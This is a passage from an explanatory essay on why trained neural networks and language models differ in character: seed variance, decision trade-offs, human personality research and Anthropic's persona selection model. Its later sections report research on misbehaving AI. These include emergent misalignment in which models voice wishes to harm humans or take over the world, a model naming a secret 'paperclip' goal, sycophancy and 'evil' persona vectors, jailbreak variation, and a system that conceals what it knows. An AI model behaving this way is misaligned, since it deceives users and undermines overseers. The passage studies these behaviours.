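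A much smaller example shows that solutions can differ without one being better. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 10,000 networks with only two artificial neurons each. The activity of the two neurons starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) after 10 units of time. In some networks, the activity moves towards the target and stops near it. In others, it circles round and reaches the target at the right moment, or passes through it and fades towards zero. Training measures only where the activity is at time 10, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these solutions. The researchers traced each network's solution back to its initial connections.

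They then trained larger networks, 400 for each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses and has to respond after the same interval has passed again. Some networks measure both intervals with a single internal process, while others use a separate process for each. During training, their responses look the same. When the researchers tried intervals longer than any in training, some networks responded repeatedly, and others responded before the second pulse arrived. Each task had only a handful of main solutions, so chance determined which of a few methods a network learned. An earlier study by another team found that networks with quite different designs mostly arrive at the same underlying computation. Turner and colleagues attributed the disagreement to their choice of tasks and their use of unfamiliar inputs.

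### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Researchers often see one random seed score higher than another and keep the higher-scoring network. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tested whether such networks are actually better by training 60,000 networks to sort small pictures into ten classes, changing only the seed. After full training, their average accuracy on 10,000 test pictures was 94.42 per cent, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 percentage points.

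Jordan then split the test pictures in half. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half scored only 0.02 percentage points above average on the second, so their high scores came almost entirely from luck with particular pictures. Jordan estimated that if the networks could be tested on unlimited pictures of the same sort, their scores would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points.

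The reason is that the networks' mistakes on different pictures were nearly independent. For example, 36.2 per cent of the networks classified one picture correctly, and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 22.0 per cent, would get both right. The actual figure was 21.8 per cent.

Jordan also derived a formula for tasks with two possible answers. It assumes that the networks are well calibrated as a group, so that if 30 per cent of them call each picture in some set a cat, about 30 per cent of those pictures really are cats. If the networks are also equally good, the variance of their test scores is about

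e / 2n

where e is their average error rate and n is the number of test pictures. With an error rate of 5 per cent and 10,000 pictures, the standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points, even though no network is better than any other.

For the question of individuality, the independence of the mistakes matters more than the size of the differences. Each fully trained network has its own set of errors and will repeat them whenever it is given the same pictures. But knowing that a network gets one picture wrong tells us almost nothing about how it will do on the next, so its peculiarities do not form a tendency. By contrast, a copy of BERT that failed on one kind of misleading sentence usually failed on the others too.

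Jordan did find real differences in some conditions, though these were in ability rather than style. When networks made only 4 passes through the training pictures instead of 64, those that did well on one half of the test tended to do well on the other. Jordan also trained BERT-Large, a bigger version of BERT, 1,000 times on a further language task. He estimated that the runs' true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the smaller version, BERT-Base. Training BERT-Large in this way is unstable, so some runs go badly.

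Real differences also appear when the test pictures differ in kind from the training pictures. For networks trained on photographs, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on new photographs but 0.257 on sketches. Jordan does not know why. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues' experiment with BERT-Base found large differences only on sentences unlike those in training.

Chance sometimes divides networks into two groups. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues trained networks to tell whether two shapes were the same. With their best method, four of five seeds produced a network that was almost perfect on unfamiliar kinds of object, while the fifth did much worse. Their other methods mostly did not produce such a split. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that networks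 trained on addition also fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group when the test sums were longer than those in training.

Networks with the same accuracy can also differ in how easily a small disturbance changes their answers. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits. All were about 99.5 per cent accurate. For each of 100 images, a checking program tried to prove that no tiny change to the pixels could alter the network's answer. It succeeded for 54 images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 across the ten networks. The networks with more successful proofs on 50 of the images nearly always had more on the other 50. This link was much weaker on a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars. Ten networks is a small sample, and a failed proof might only mean that the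 program reached its five-minute limit. Still, the digit-reading networks come closer than Jordan's to having a lasting individual tendency, because the difference between them extends across many images and has almost no effect on their accuracy.

### Language models from several seeds

BERT dates from 2018, and the copies in McCoy and colleagues' experiment all shared the same first stage of training, called pretraining. Repeating pretraining is expensive, but several teams have now done it for newer kinds of language model.

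van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 pretraining runs. They used models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and ten seeds for each size. The seed set both the initial weights and how the program arranged the training text. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy and went through the same stages of learning at about the same time. Only two runs stood out, both of them among the largest models, and both had suffered sudden jumps in error during training.

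Individual answers were much less consistent. On multiple-choice science questions, agreement between seeds had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5 per cent. Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7, and fell while the models were still improving.

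In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) examined this pattern more closely in some of the same models. They compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds gave to each possible next word. At first, every model treats all words as almost equally likely. The models then learn how common each word is, which makes them more alike. Next they begin to use the preceding text, each in its own way, which quickly makes them less alike. After about 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, they slowly become more alike again.

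Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest ended up about as far apart as they had begun, although at the beginning they were alike only because they had not learned anything yet. At the end of training, models trained from different seeds agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but less well on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. This is probably because the training text contains thousands of examples of a common word but only a few of a rare one, so chance has more effect on what a model learns about rare words.

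*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found much the same for grammar. It tested 34 grammatical patterns in models trained under 96 different conditions, with three seeds for each. Results usually differed little between seeds, and the patterns that differed most tended to be ones the models had learned badly. Models trained from different seeds can also have similar internal organisation. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a small model's parts respond to different kinds of text, and the maps from four seeds have very similar large-scale structure.

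Further training adds its own chance differences. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same additional training of a model with different seeds, and the scores varied about twice as much as the sampling error of the 1,000-question test. Independent mistakes on single questions, like those of Jordan's networks, would not normally produce so wide a spread, so some of the runs were probably better than others.

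A base model, which has learned only to predict text, becomes an assistant through post-training. Seeds seem to have little effect on some of the opinions a model acquires in post-training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested five ways of post-training three models, with three seeds each, and found that the models' agreement with a political party's positions varied only slightly from seed to seed. Refusals depend more on chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models and found that which requests a model refuses depends much more on its particular pretraining run than on its training data. They also found that even repeating a run with the same seed gives a noticeably different pattern of refusals.

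The models in the two studies that followed pretraining most closely had at most 410 million weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Comparing commercial models with one another can't isolate the effect of chance, because they also differ in design and data. If reconvergence keeps getting faster as models grow, models of commercial size might agree more on ordinary text than these small ones do. They might still differ on unfamiliar problems, as the copies of BERT did despite agreeing on almost all ordinary sentences.

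## Trade-offs that every problem solver must settle

Chance can determine which method a network learns when several work equally well. Dispositions can also come from a shortage of time or knowledge, because a solver must then decide when to stop working on a problem, whether to try something new, and whether to answer when it is unsure. When a person makes such decisions consistently, others call that person hasty or careful, bold or timid.

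### Working with too little

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) included this shortage in his definition of intelligence: a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings despite having "insufficient knowledge and resources" for the problems it faces.

Such a system is finite, works in real time and is open. A finite system has roughly constant speed and memory, so it has to ration them. Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and that a solution is worth less the later it comes. An open system may be given tasks with any content, including tasks its present skills do not cover.

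Wang concludes that such a system can never guarantee that its solution is correct or the best, because the future may not resemble the past and a system short of time has to ignore some possibilities it has identified as relevant. Wang also argues that solving a problem doesn't show that the system had enough knowledge and time, because the shortage exists when the system starts on the problem.

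By this definition, a sorting program that always follows the same procedure has no intelligence, however useful it is. Like the definition used so far, Wang's excludes instinct and counts only what a system learns in its own lifetime. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving slightly more weight to success at tasks, which would be closer to how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts. Either way, an intelligent system has to leave some things out, but the definition does not determine which, so two equally able systems might leave out different things.

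### Fast or accurate

Suppose a solver has to choose between two answers that are equally likely at first. Clues arrive one at a time, and each points to the right answer with probability 0.6. The solver stops when one answer leads by k clues.

If k is 2, we can take the clues in pairs. Both point to the right answer with probability 0.36 and both to the wrong one with probability 0.16. Otherwise they cancel out and the solver starts again with the next pair. It is therefore wrong in 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 31 per cent, of cases. It needs 1 / 0.52 pairs on average, or about four clues.

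The same reasoning works for any k. Opposing clues cancel, so only the lead matters, and each clue of lead multiplies the odds of being right by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The error rate e and the average number of clues N are

e = 1 / (1 + 1.5^k)

N = k(1 − 2e) / 0.2

The 0.2 is the average amount by which each clue moves the count towards the right answer. The last column of the table shows what the solver earns on average if a right answer is worth 1 and each clue costs 0.01:

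| Lead required (k) | Errors (%) | Average number of clues | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 0.590 |
| 2 | 31 | 4 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 23 | 8 | 0.690 |
| 4 | 16 | 13 | 0.701 |
| 5 | 12 | 19 | 0.692 |
| 6 | 8 | 25 | 0.668 |
| 10 | 2 | 48 | 0.500 |

Raising k from 2 to 6 cuts errors by about three-quarters but takes more than six times as long. The best k depends on the price. At this price it is 4, with 3 and 5 close behind and nearly equal. The solver with k = 3 makes about twice as many errors as the one with k = 5 but uses less than half as many clues. Judged only by their earnings, the two would seem equally able, but anyone who watched them work would call the first hasty and the second careful.

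Exploration involves a similar trade-off, since trying a neglected lever costs something now and may pay off later.

### Guess or abstain

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and silence earns nothing. A solver that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p)c on average by guessing. This is more than zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

In a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, the solver should guess only when it is more than 50 per cent confident. If a mistake does nine times as much harm, as it might when a nurse is unsure of a dose, the threshold is 90 per cent.

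Two solvers with the same knowledge can get very different scores. Suppose each is 90 per cent confident on 50 questions and 30 per cent confident on another 50, and that these confidences are accurate. A cautious solver answers only the first 50 and gets 45 right and 5 wrong. A bold one answers everything and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The bold solver wins by 60 to 45 if there is no penalty for wrong answers, but the cautious one wins by 40 to 20 if c = 1. They tie when c is 3/7, because the threshold for answering is then 30 per cent.

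Language models differ in this way too. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Scores run from −100 to 100. Refusals aren't penalized, and a score of 0 means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones, so c is 1. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the 40 models in an early round scored above 0, the score a model would get by refusing every question.

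Models with similar general ability can still score differently on this test. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports scores on the firm's broader Intelligence Index of 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Carbon scored 54 on AA-Omniscience, ahead of its competitors, often by a wide margin. The article describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, or give a false answer as if it were true.

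A score of 54 does not by itself show how willing a model is to guess. On 100 questions, a model could reach it by getting 54 right and declining to answer the rest, or by answering all of them and getting 77 right and 23 wrong.

The models also ran at different effort settings in the Intelligence Index, with Carbon at high and the other two at maximum. These settings control how much a model reasons, which might change how often it guesses. Frequent guessing can also come from misjudging what one knows, which is a lack of ability rather than boldness. A model with a strict threshold will still guess often if it is 80 per cent confident of answers that are right only 30 per cent of the time. To distinguish the two, a tester would have to compare each model's confidence with its accuracy, and then change the penalty to see whether the model adjusts.

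### Traits as settings

Several theories treat personality traits as lasting settings for trade-offs of this kind. One is the cybernetic theory of the Big Five, which the psychologist Colin DeYoung proposed in 2015. Cybernetics is the study of systems that use feedback to pursue goals, as a thermostat does. In this theory, all people have the same basic mechanisms for pursuing goals, but the mechanisms are set differently in each person. Extraversion reflects how strongly a person responds to possible rewards, and neuroticism reflects the strength of their response to threat and uncertainty. Conscientiousness protects long-term goals from distraction, openness governs the exploration of ideas, and agreeableness helps people fit their goals to those of others.

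A program that learns from rewards needs a learning rate, which determines how far each new experience changes its estimates. It also needs a weight for later rewards and a degree of randomness in its choices. In 2002, the neuroscientist Kenji Doya suggested that in the brain, acetylcholine controls the learning rate, serotonin the weight on later rewards, and noradrenaline the randomness, while dopamine carries the reward prediction error.

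Changing one of these numbers can look like a change of character. In the earlier example of the possibly broken lever, a learner that gave more weight to later coins gave up after three failures instead of one, and an observer might call this more patient learner persistent. The experiments on mice with steering wheels fit Doya's account of dopamine, but the rest of the scheme is more speculative. Each of these chemicals also has other functions in the brain, so nobody can infer a person's patience from a serotonin level.

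A learner must have some learning rate, but this does not explain why learning rates differ between individuals. Models of animal populations offer an explanation. Suppose some birds search for food and others join them when they find it. A searcher gets 6 units a day, and a joiner gets 10 units multiplied by the share of searchers in the flock. If 80 per cent search, a joiner gets 8 units, so joining becomes more common. If only 40 per cent search, a joiner gets 4, so joining becomes rarer. The flock settles at 60 per cent searchers, where searchers and joiners both get 6 units.

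This keeps two behaviours in the flock, but not necessarily two kinds of bird, since every bird could search 60 per cent of the time. For lasting types to form, each bird needs another reason to stick to one role, such as skill that grows with practice.

In *Life-history trade-offs favour the evolution of animal personalities* (2007), Max Wolf and colleagues gave a reason caution might also carry over between situations. In their model, some animals have fewer offspring now in exchange for better prospects later. They have more to lose by dying young, so they do best to be careful both with predators and in fights. Animals with poorer prospects do best to take risks in both. The two types can coexist, and neither is better at solving problems.

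### Ability and personality in people

If traits are settings, they need not rise or fall with ability, just as the solvers with k = 3 and k = 5 earned almost the same. The largest body of evidence on people is in *Of Anchors & Sails* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), which combines thousands of studies of 79 personality traits and 97 mental abilities. It describes personality as what a person typically does, thinks and feels, and intelligence as what a person is capable of. The studies date from 1925 to 2013, according to the *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database*, which holds the data.

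One appendix, *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, gives each trait's correlation with general mental ability, corrected for the unreliability of the tests. Another, *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, repeats the calculation without Project Talent, a survey of about 354,500 people that outweighs all the other studies for some traits:

| Trait | All studies | Without Project Talent |
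|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Neuroticism | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Extraversion | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Interest in ideas | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Industriousness | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Compassion | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Uneven temper | −0.29 | −0.08 |
| Cautiousness | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| Risk taking | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Among the Big Five, only openness has more than a weak link with ability. Their correlation is 0.26, which means that, if both follow bell curves, a person of above-average ability has a 58 per cent chance of being above average in openness. For interest in ideas, a part of openness, the chance is 63 per cent. *Of Anchors & Sails* argues that links outside openness matter too, and reports sizable ones for industriousness, compassion and temper. But these shrink greatly when one survey, Project Talent, is excluded, and the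 link for compassion disappears. Project Talent supplied 99 per cent of the participants used to calculate that link.

Cautiousness and risk taking come closest to the trade-offs described above, and both are almost unrelated to ability. Scientific American's *How Does IQ Relate to Personality?*, an analysis of 478 people in Oregon, found a correlation of −0.02 between cautiousness and IQ. This is consistent with several levels of caution working about equally well, but it could also happen if caution helped in some situations and hurt in others, or if people described their own caution inaccurately.

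Later work has not changed the picture much. *Personality and good business judgement* (2025) again reports that openness is the personality trait that best predicts intelligence, with correlations rarely above 0.30. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) pooled earlier meta-analyses of intelligence, personality, emotional intelligence and creativity, and found a common factor that seems to represent how well adjusted a person is. This factor was closely linked to people's ratings of their own emotional skills, so it might partly reflect a habit of describing oneself favourably.

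These correlations depend partly on how the tests are built. According to *Non-Cognitive Predictors* (2025), psychologists built the Big Five test to avoid overlap with measures of intelligence, which would keep the correlations low. Other questionnaires raise them. In the Oregon data, IQ had a correlation of 0.42 with "intellectual engagement", but people rating themselves on that scale report whether they have a rich vocabulary, which is close to reporting how able they are. Scientific American reports DeYoung's view that the division between ability and personality is largely one of method, since psychologists measure ability with tests and personality with questionnaires. A test of self-control could measure conscientiousness, which is a personality trait.

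A reliable correlation can have more than one possible cause. *Of Anchors & Sails* gives a correlation of −0.18 between depression and general ability and suggests several explanations. In a poor or threatening environment, the brain might save energy by reducing mental effort and the willingness to take risks. Depression might instead impair thinking directly, or low ability might make a person more prone to worry and negative feelings.

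None of these figures can show that a mind without traits is possible, because everyone in these studies had both a mind and a personality. A correlation of zero between ability and cautiousness means that able people are no more or less cautious than others on average. Each of them still has some level of cautiousness, just as every tall person would still have an eye colour if height and eye colour were uncorrelated.

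People of equal ability differ in personality almost as much as people in general. Openness correlates with ability at 0.26, so its standard deviation among people of the same ability is still about 97 per cent of that in the whole population. For the traits with correlations near zero, holding ability constant makes practically no difference to the variation.

### Would an ideal solver have fixed settings?

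For each problem, an ideal solver would find out how hard it is to get a clue and how bad a mistake would be, then choose the best k and the best threshold for guessing. The formula for the threshold contains c but nothing about the solver, so two ideal solvers with the same knowledge would act alike whenever one choice was clearly best. Someone who saw one of them hesitate would learn only about the problem. On this view, hastiness and timidity are failures to adjust to the problem, and they should become less common as intelligence increases.

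But finding the right setting also takes time. When each clue reduces earnings by 0.01, changing k from 3 to 4 raises average earnings by only 0.011. If working out the best k takes as long as collecting two clues, it reduces earnings by 0.02, so a solver that faces the problem once does better to keep the k it already has. The same is true of the solver with k = 5, so both can sensibly keep their current settings.

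A solver could try to work out whether the calculation is worth making, but that also takes time, as does deciding how carefully to work it out. At some point it has to act on a default it has not examined. Wang's conditions lead to the same conclusion, since a system without time to consider every possible solution can't consider every possible setting either.

Sometimes the problem also leaves out information that an ideal solver would use. A person who asks a language model for the date of a battle may be doing a crossword or checking a textbook, and a wrong answer matters more for the textbook. If the person states the penalty c for a wrong answer, the model can easily apply the threshold, and a fixed willingness to guess is then a fault. If nobody states c, the model has to assume a value, which its training will have influenced.

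Keeping a default makes sense only while the stakes stay roughly the same. If the deduction for each clue falls to 0.001, a solver that keeps k = 4 scores 0.82, although k = 11 would score 0.93. If the deduction rises to 0.05, k = 4 scores only 0.16, while k = 1 scores 0.55. These losses are large enough to justify some thought, so a capable solver should at least notice when it is in a hurry. It could also work out a good setting once for each familiar kind of problem and remember it, which spreads the effort over many uses. It might then use k = 11 for tax returns and k = 1 for choosing a queue at the supermarket.

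Such a solver could still be hasty or careful compared with others. Near the best setting for each kind of problem, a small change makes performance only slightly worse, so one solver could be slightly quick at everything and another slightly slow. Both would take longer over a tax return than over choosing a queue, but the quick one would finish first each time, which would make its quickness a trait. However, a solver that learned each default separately might be quick with tax returns and slow to choose a queue. It would have many habits but no general tendency towards haste.

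## How language models acquire a character and how copies diverge

If a language model isn't told how much a wrong answer would matter, it uses a default from its training. That training also gives it a tone, a sense of humour and a way of declining requests. Developers choose some of these traits, but others seem unintended, and a theory published in February 2026 offers an explanation of where those come from.

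### From predicting text to answering questions

During pretraining, a base model learns to predict what comes next in a vast collection of books, articles, code and online conversations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting well requires more than memorizing phrases. A model needs a method of multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and it needs the rules of chess to continue records of varied chess games.

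Much of the text a model is trained on is by people or about them, so predicting it also depends on character. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model learns to enact this way personas.

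Even before post-training, a base model can serve as a crude assistant. If someone gives it a conversation that ends where the assistant's reply to a user's question should begin, it writes what such an assistant would probably say. Post-training uses many such conversations to adjust the model's weights, making helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful or inaccurate ones less probable.

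### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that post-training doesn't fundamentally change what a model does, which is enact characters. Post-training picks out one character, which they call the Assistant, and fills in its personality, beliefs and goals. These traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. The researchers credit the general idea to other writers, going back to 2022.

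The theory predicts that training a model to give a certain answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, which will also affect its behavior on other tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests. The models' output then also included wishes to harm humans or take over the world, although the training examples mentioned neither.

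An invented calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that the model at first gives a probability of 90 per cent to the Assistant being competent and honest, 9 per cent to its being careless and 1 per cent to its being malicious. Suppose too that these three characters would slip a security flaw into an answer 1, 30 and 90 per cent of the time. Each flawed training example multiplies a character's probability by the chance that this character would have written it, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 100 per cent:

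| Character | Before training (%) | After one flawed answer (%) | After two (%) | After three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Careless | 9 | 60 | 49.7 | 25 |
| Malicious | 1 | 20 | 49.7 | 75 |

After three examples, malice is the leading explanation, and a malicious character would do other harmful things too. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have supplied it about equally often, so the probabilities would have stayed at 90, 9 and 1. This matches experiments in which researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it explicitly. Training then no longer made the model broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns different things from being praised for bullying and being praised for playing a bully in a school play. But they consider it somewhat too strong to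 treat all post-training as a revision of probabilities like the one in the table.

Statements about a character can also change its behaviour. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", without any examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. This is stronger evidence than explaining a surprising result after the fact, because the researchers changed the descriptions and then looked for the effect.

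### Human habits and reused machinery

Assistants also have habits that suit a human better than a computer program. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if panicking while it played Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Developers are unlikely to have rewarded this. A more plausible source is the training text, in which people under pressure often panic.

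In a test with Claude Opus 4, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning, which mentioned a secret goal but stopped before naming it. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI disasters. The opening words forced the model to name some secret goal, so this is poor evidence that it had one. But it does suggest that a model draws on such writing when it has to invent a character.

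Researchers can look for the same reuse inside the network with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the network's activity into patterns called features. An autoencoder trained on a base model usually works well on the assistant made from it, which suggests that post-training leaves most features unchanged. In a version of GPT-4o that had become malicious after narrow training, researchers found a feature that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The harmful behaviour increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they weakened it.

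Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased. Features that a model learned from human text may be easier for people to interpret than features it learned in post-training, so researchers may be finding the reused features because they can recognise those.

### How much the theory leaves out

Some behaviour fits no character well. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning but began its answer by calling the sum incorrect, then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying, and failing, to portray a knowledgeable assistant who also tends to answer "no" to such questions. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because very little could count against it if human-like behaviour is taken as support and strange behaviour as a failed performance.

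A disposition could also belong to the whole system and to none of its characters. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model*, a model can enact Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could do this by portraying an Alice who lies, or by answering as Alice on most subjects and switching to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob really doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the system as a whole reliably conceals what it knows.

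Opinions differ on how far the network has goals of its own, separate from the Assistant's. At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, that the network has alien goals and merely plays the Assistant. At the other is the view that the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues don't settle on either, though they think some observations count against the extremes. For example, outside conversations, a post-trained model mostly continues text just as a base model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversational layout, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote more of the file.

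They also report an exception, in which they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage where a user is about to flip a coin to choose between two tasks. The model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. In one version, heads led to a probability puzzle, which the model prefers, and tails to planning a mass poisoning, which it avoids. It continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The model tended to favour the preferred task across 50 variants of the passage, while the base model gave each outcome a probability of around 50 per cent. Post-training had therefore produced a preference that affected what the model wrote even when it was writing the user's words.

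More post-training could make the theory less accurate, because it gives a model more chances to learn behaviour that no character in the text displays. Developers greatly increased the amount of post-training during 2025. Marks and colleagues have not noticed the theory becoming less accurate since then, but they think it might.

### No personality, or many?

A base model can play a shy poet on one page and a boastful salesman on the next. It uses what it has learned to handle passages it has never seen, so it counts as intelligent in the sense used here, but it doesn't keep to one character. If personality is a set of lasting traits, the characters have personalities in the way Hamlet does, and the base model seems to have none. Its indifference in the coin test also suggests that it has none.

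Even so, a base model may have a recognisable style, as a novelist with a hundred characters may. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected passages from four base models of similar size and trained another network to identify which model had written each one. It was right 87 per cent of the time on new passages, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Removing punctuation and special characters lowered this to 75 per cent, so the models differed partly in layout. They also differed in their words, and the simplest explanation is that the four developers used different collections of text. These base models had lasting tendencies that distinguished them, although the tendencies may have been no more than using certain words more often.

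A base model also may not be able to solve a problem without portraying somebody. It has learned from both good and bad code, and when it continues a file, it predicts the most probable code, which is often mediocre. A file that looks like an expert's work should get a better continuation than one that looks like a beginner's. The skill the model shows then depends on the implied author, even if the text never mentions one.

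This is not true of problem solvers in general. Marks and colleagues note that programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from human games. Such programs have habits of play, which might differ from one program to another, but they have no stock of human characters to draw on. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the theory for general readers, states that the company "wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like". If the theory is correct, that difficulty comes from starting with human writing, so it would support the claim that assistants trained this way resemble people, but not that everything intelligent does.

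### Finding a trait inside the network

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to locate a single trait in a model's activity. To find sycophancy, or insincere flattery, a program writes prompts that lead the model to flatter and other prompts that lead it to do the opposite. It records the network's activity during both sets of replies and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

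The result is a list of numbers called a persona vector. Adding the vector for flattery to the network's activity while the model writes makes it flatter the user more. The researchers did the same for a tendency to make up facts and for a trait they called "evil", in two fairly small models. They could also use the vectors to predict replies. If the activity matched the "evil" vector strongly before a reply began, the reply usually showed that trait.

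Traits measured like this can change within hours. Instructions, attempts at manipulation or just a long conversation may shift them, and Anthropic describes the traits of language models as highly fluid. Anyone testing a model for personality therefore has to repeat the test in different conversations, not only several times in one.

The experiments also bear on whether character and ability can vary separately. When the researchers trained a model on data that gave it a bad trait and then subtracted the vector, the trait faded but the model became less able. When they instead added the vector during training, which removed the pressure on the model to develop the trait itself, the model kept nearly all of its ability. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly and found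 that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, so the models changed in ability as well as warmth. Anyone comparing equally able models has to exclude cases like this or find a way of training warmth that does less damage.

### Telling models apart by their writing

Models trained as assistants are easier to tell apart than base models. Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 replies from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each model to identify which model wrote a reply, then tested it on the remaining 1,000 from each. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

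To find out what gave the models away, they altered the replies and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

| What the classifier received | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| The original replies | 97 |
| A translation into Chinese | 92 |
| A paraphrase | 91 |
| The same words in random order | 89 |
| Only the layout, such as headings, lists and bold type | 73 |
| A summary of one paragraph | 58 |
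| The same letters in random order | 39 |

Much of the difference between the models is in vocabulary. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often began with phrases such as "based on the text". But another language model's translations and paraphrases replaced most of these expressions and lowered the classifier's accuracy by only a few points. Even with summaries, the classifier was right more often than not, so the models must also have differed in what they included. When a language model compared the replies, it described GPT-4o's as more detailed and Claude's as more direct.

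The differences carried over to new prompts. In a separate test with four smaller assistants, a classifier trained on replies to one collection of prompts correctly identified which assistant wrote the replies to other collections 88 to 99 per cent of the time. But changing the method a single model used to pick words at random made almost no recognisable difference. A classifier trying to tell two such methods apart was right at most 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

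A classifier can tell models apart with high accuracy even if they differ only a little, because it can add up hundreds of slight preferences that no reader would notice. On a scale from 0 to 1, replies to the same prompt had an average word overlap of 0.66 if they came from the same model and 0.50 if they came from two different models.

Sun and colleagues traced part of the difference to training data. They took base models from two companies, Llama and Gemma, and trained both on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling Llama's replies from Gemma's fell from 96.5 per cent to 59.8, where guessing would give about 50. They then trained two copies of a third base model, Qwen, one on Llama's replies and the other on Gemma's. The classifier could tell those copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time. So a model trained on another model's output may also pick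 up its manner.

None of these tests compared the models' ability. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer. It tested eighteen models and had another language model grade the answers against detailed rubrics. The best models had become similar in basic reasoning but still differed widely in how readily they gave in to a user's mistaken opinion. AA-Omniscience showed that models also vary in their willingness to guess. Models that reason equally well can therefore behave differently, at least when different companies train them.

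### Personality tests for chatbots

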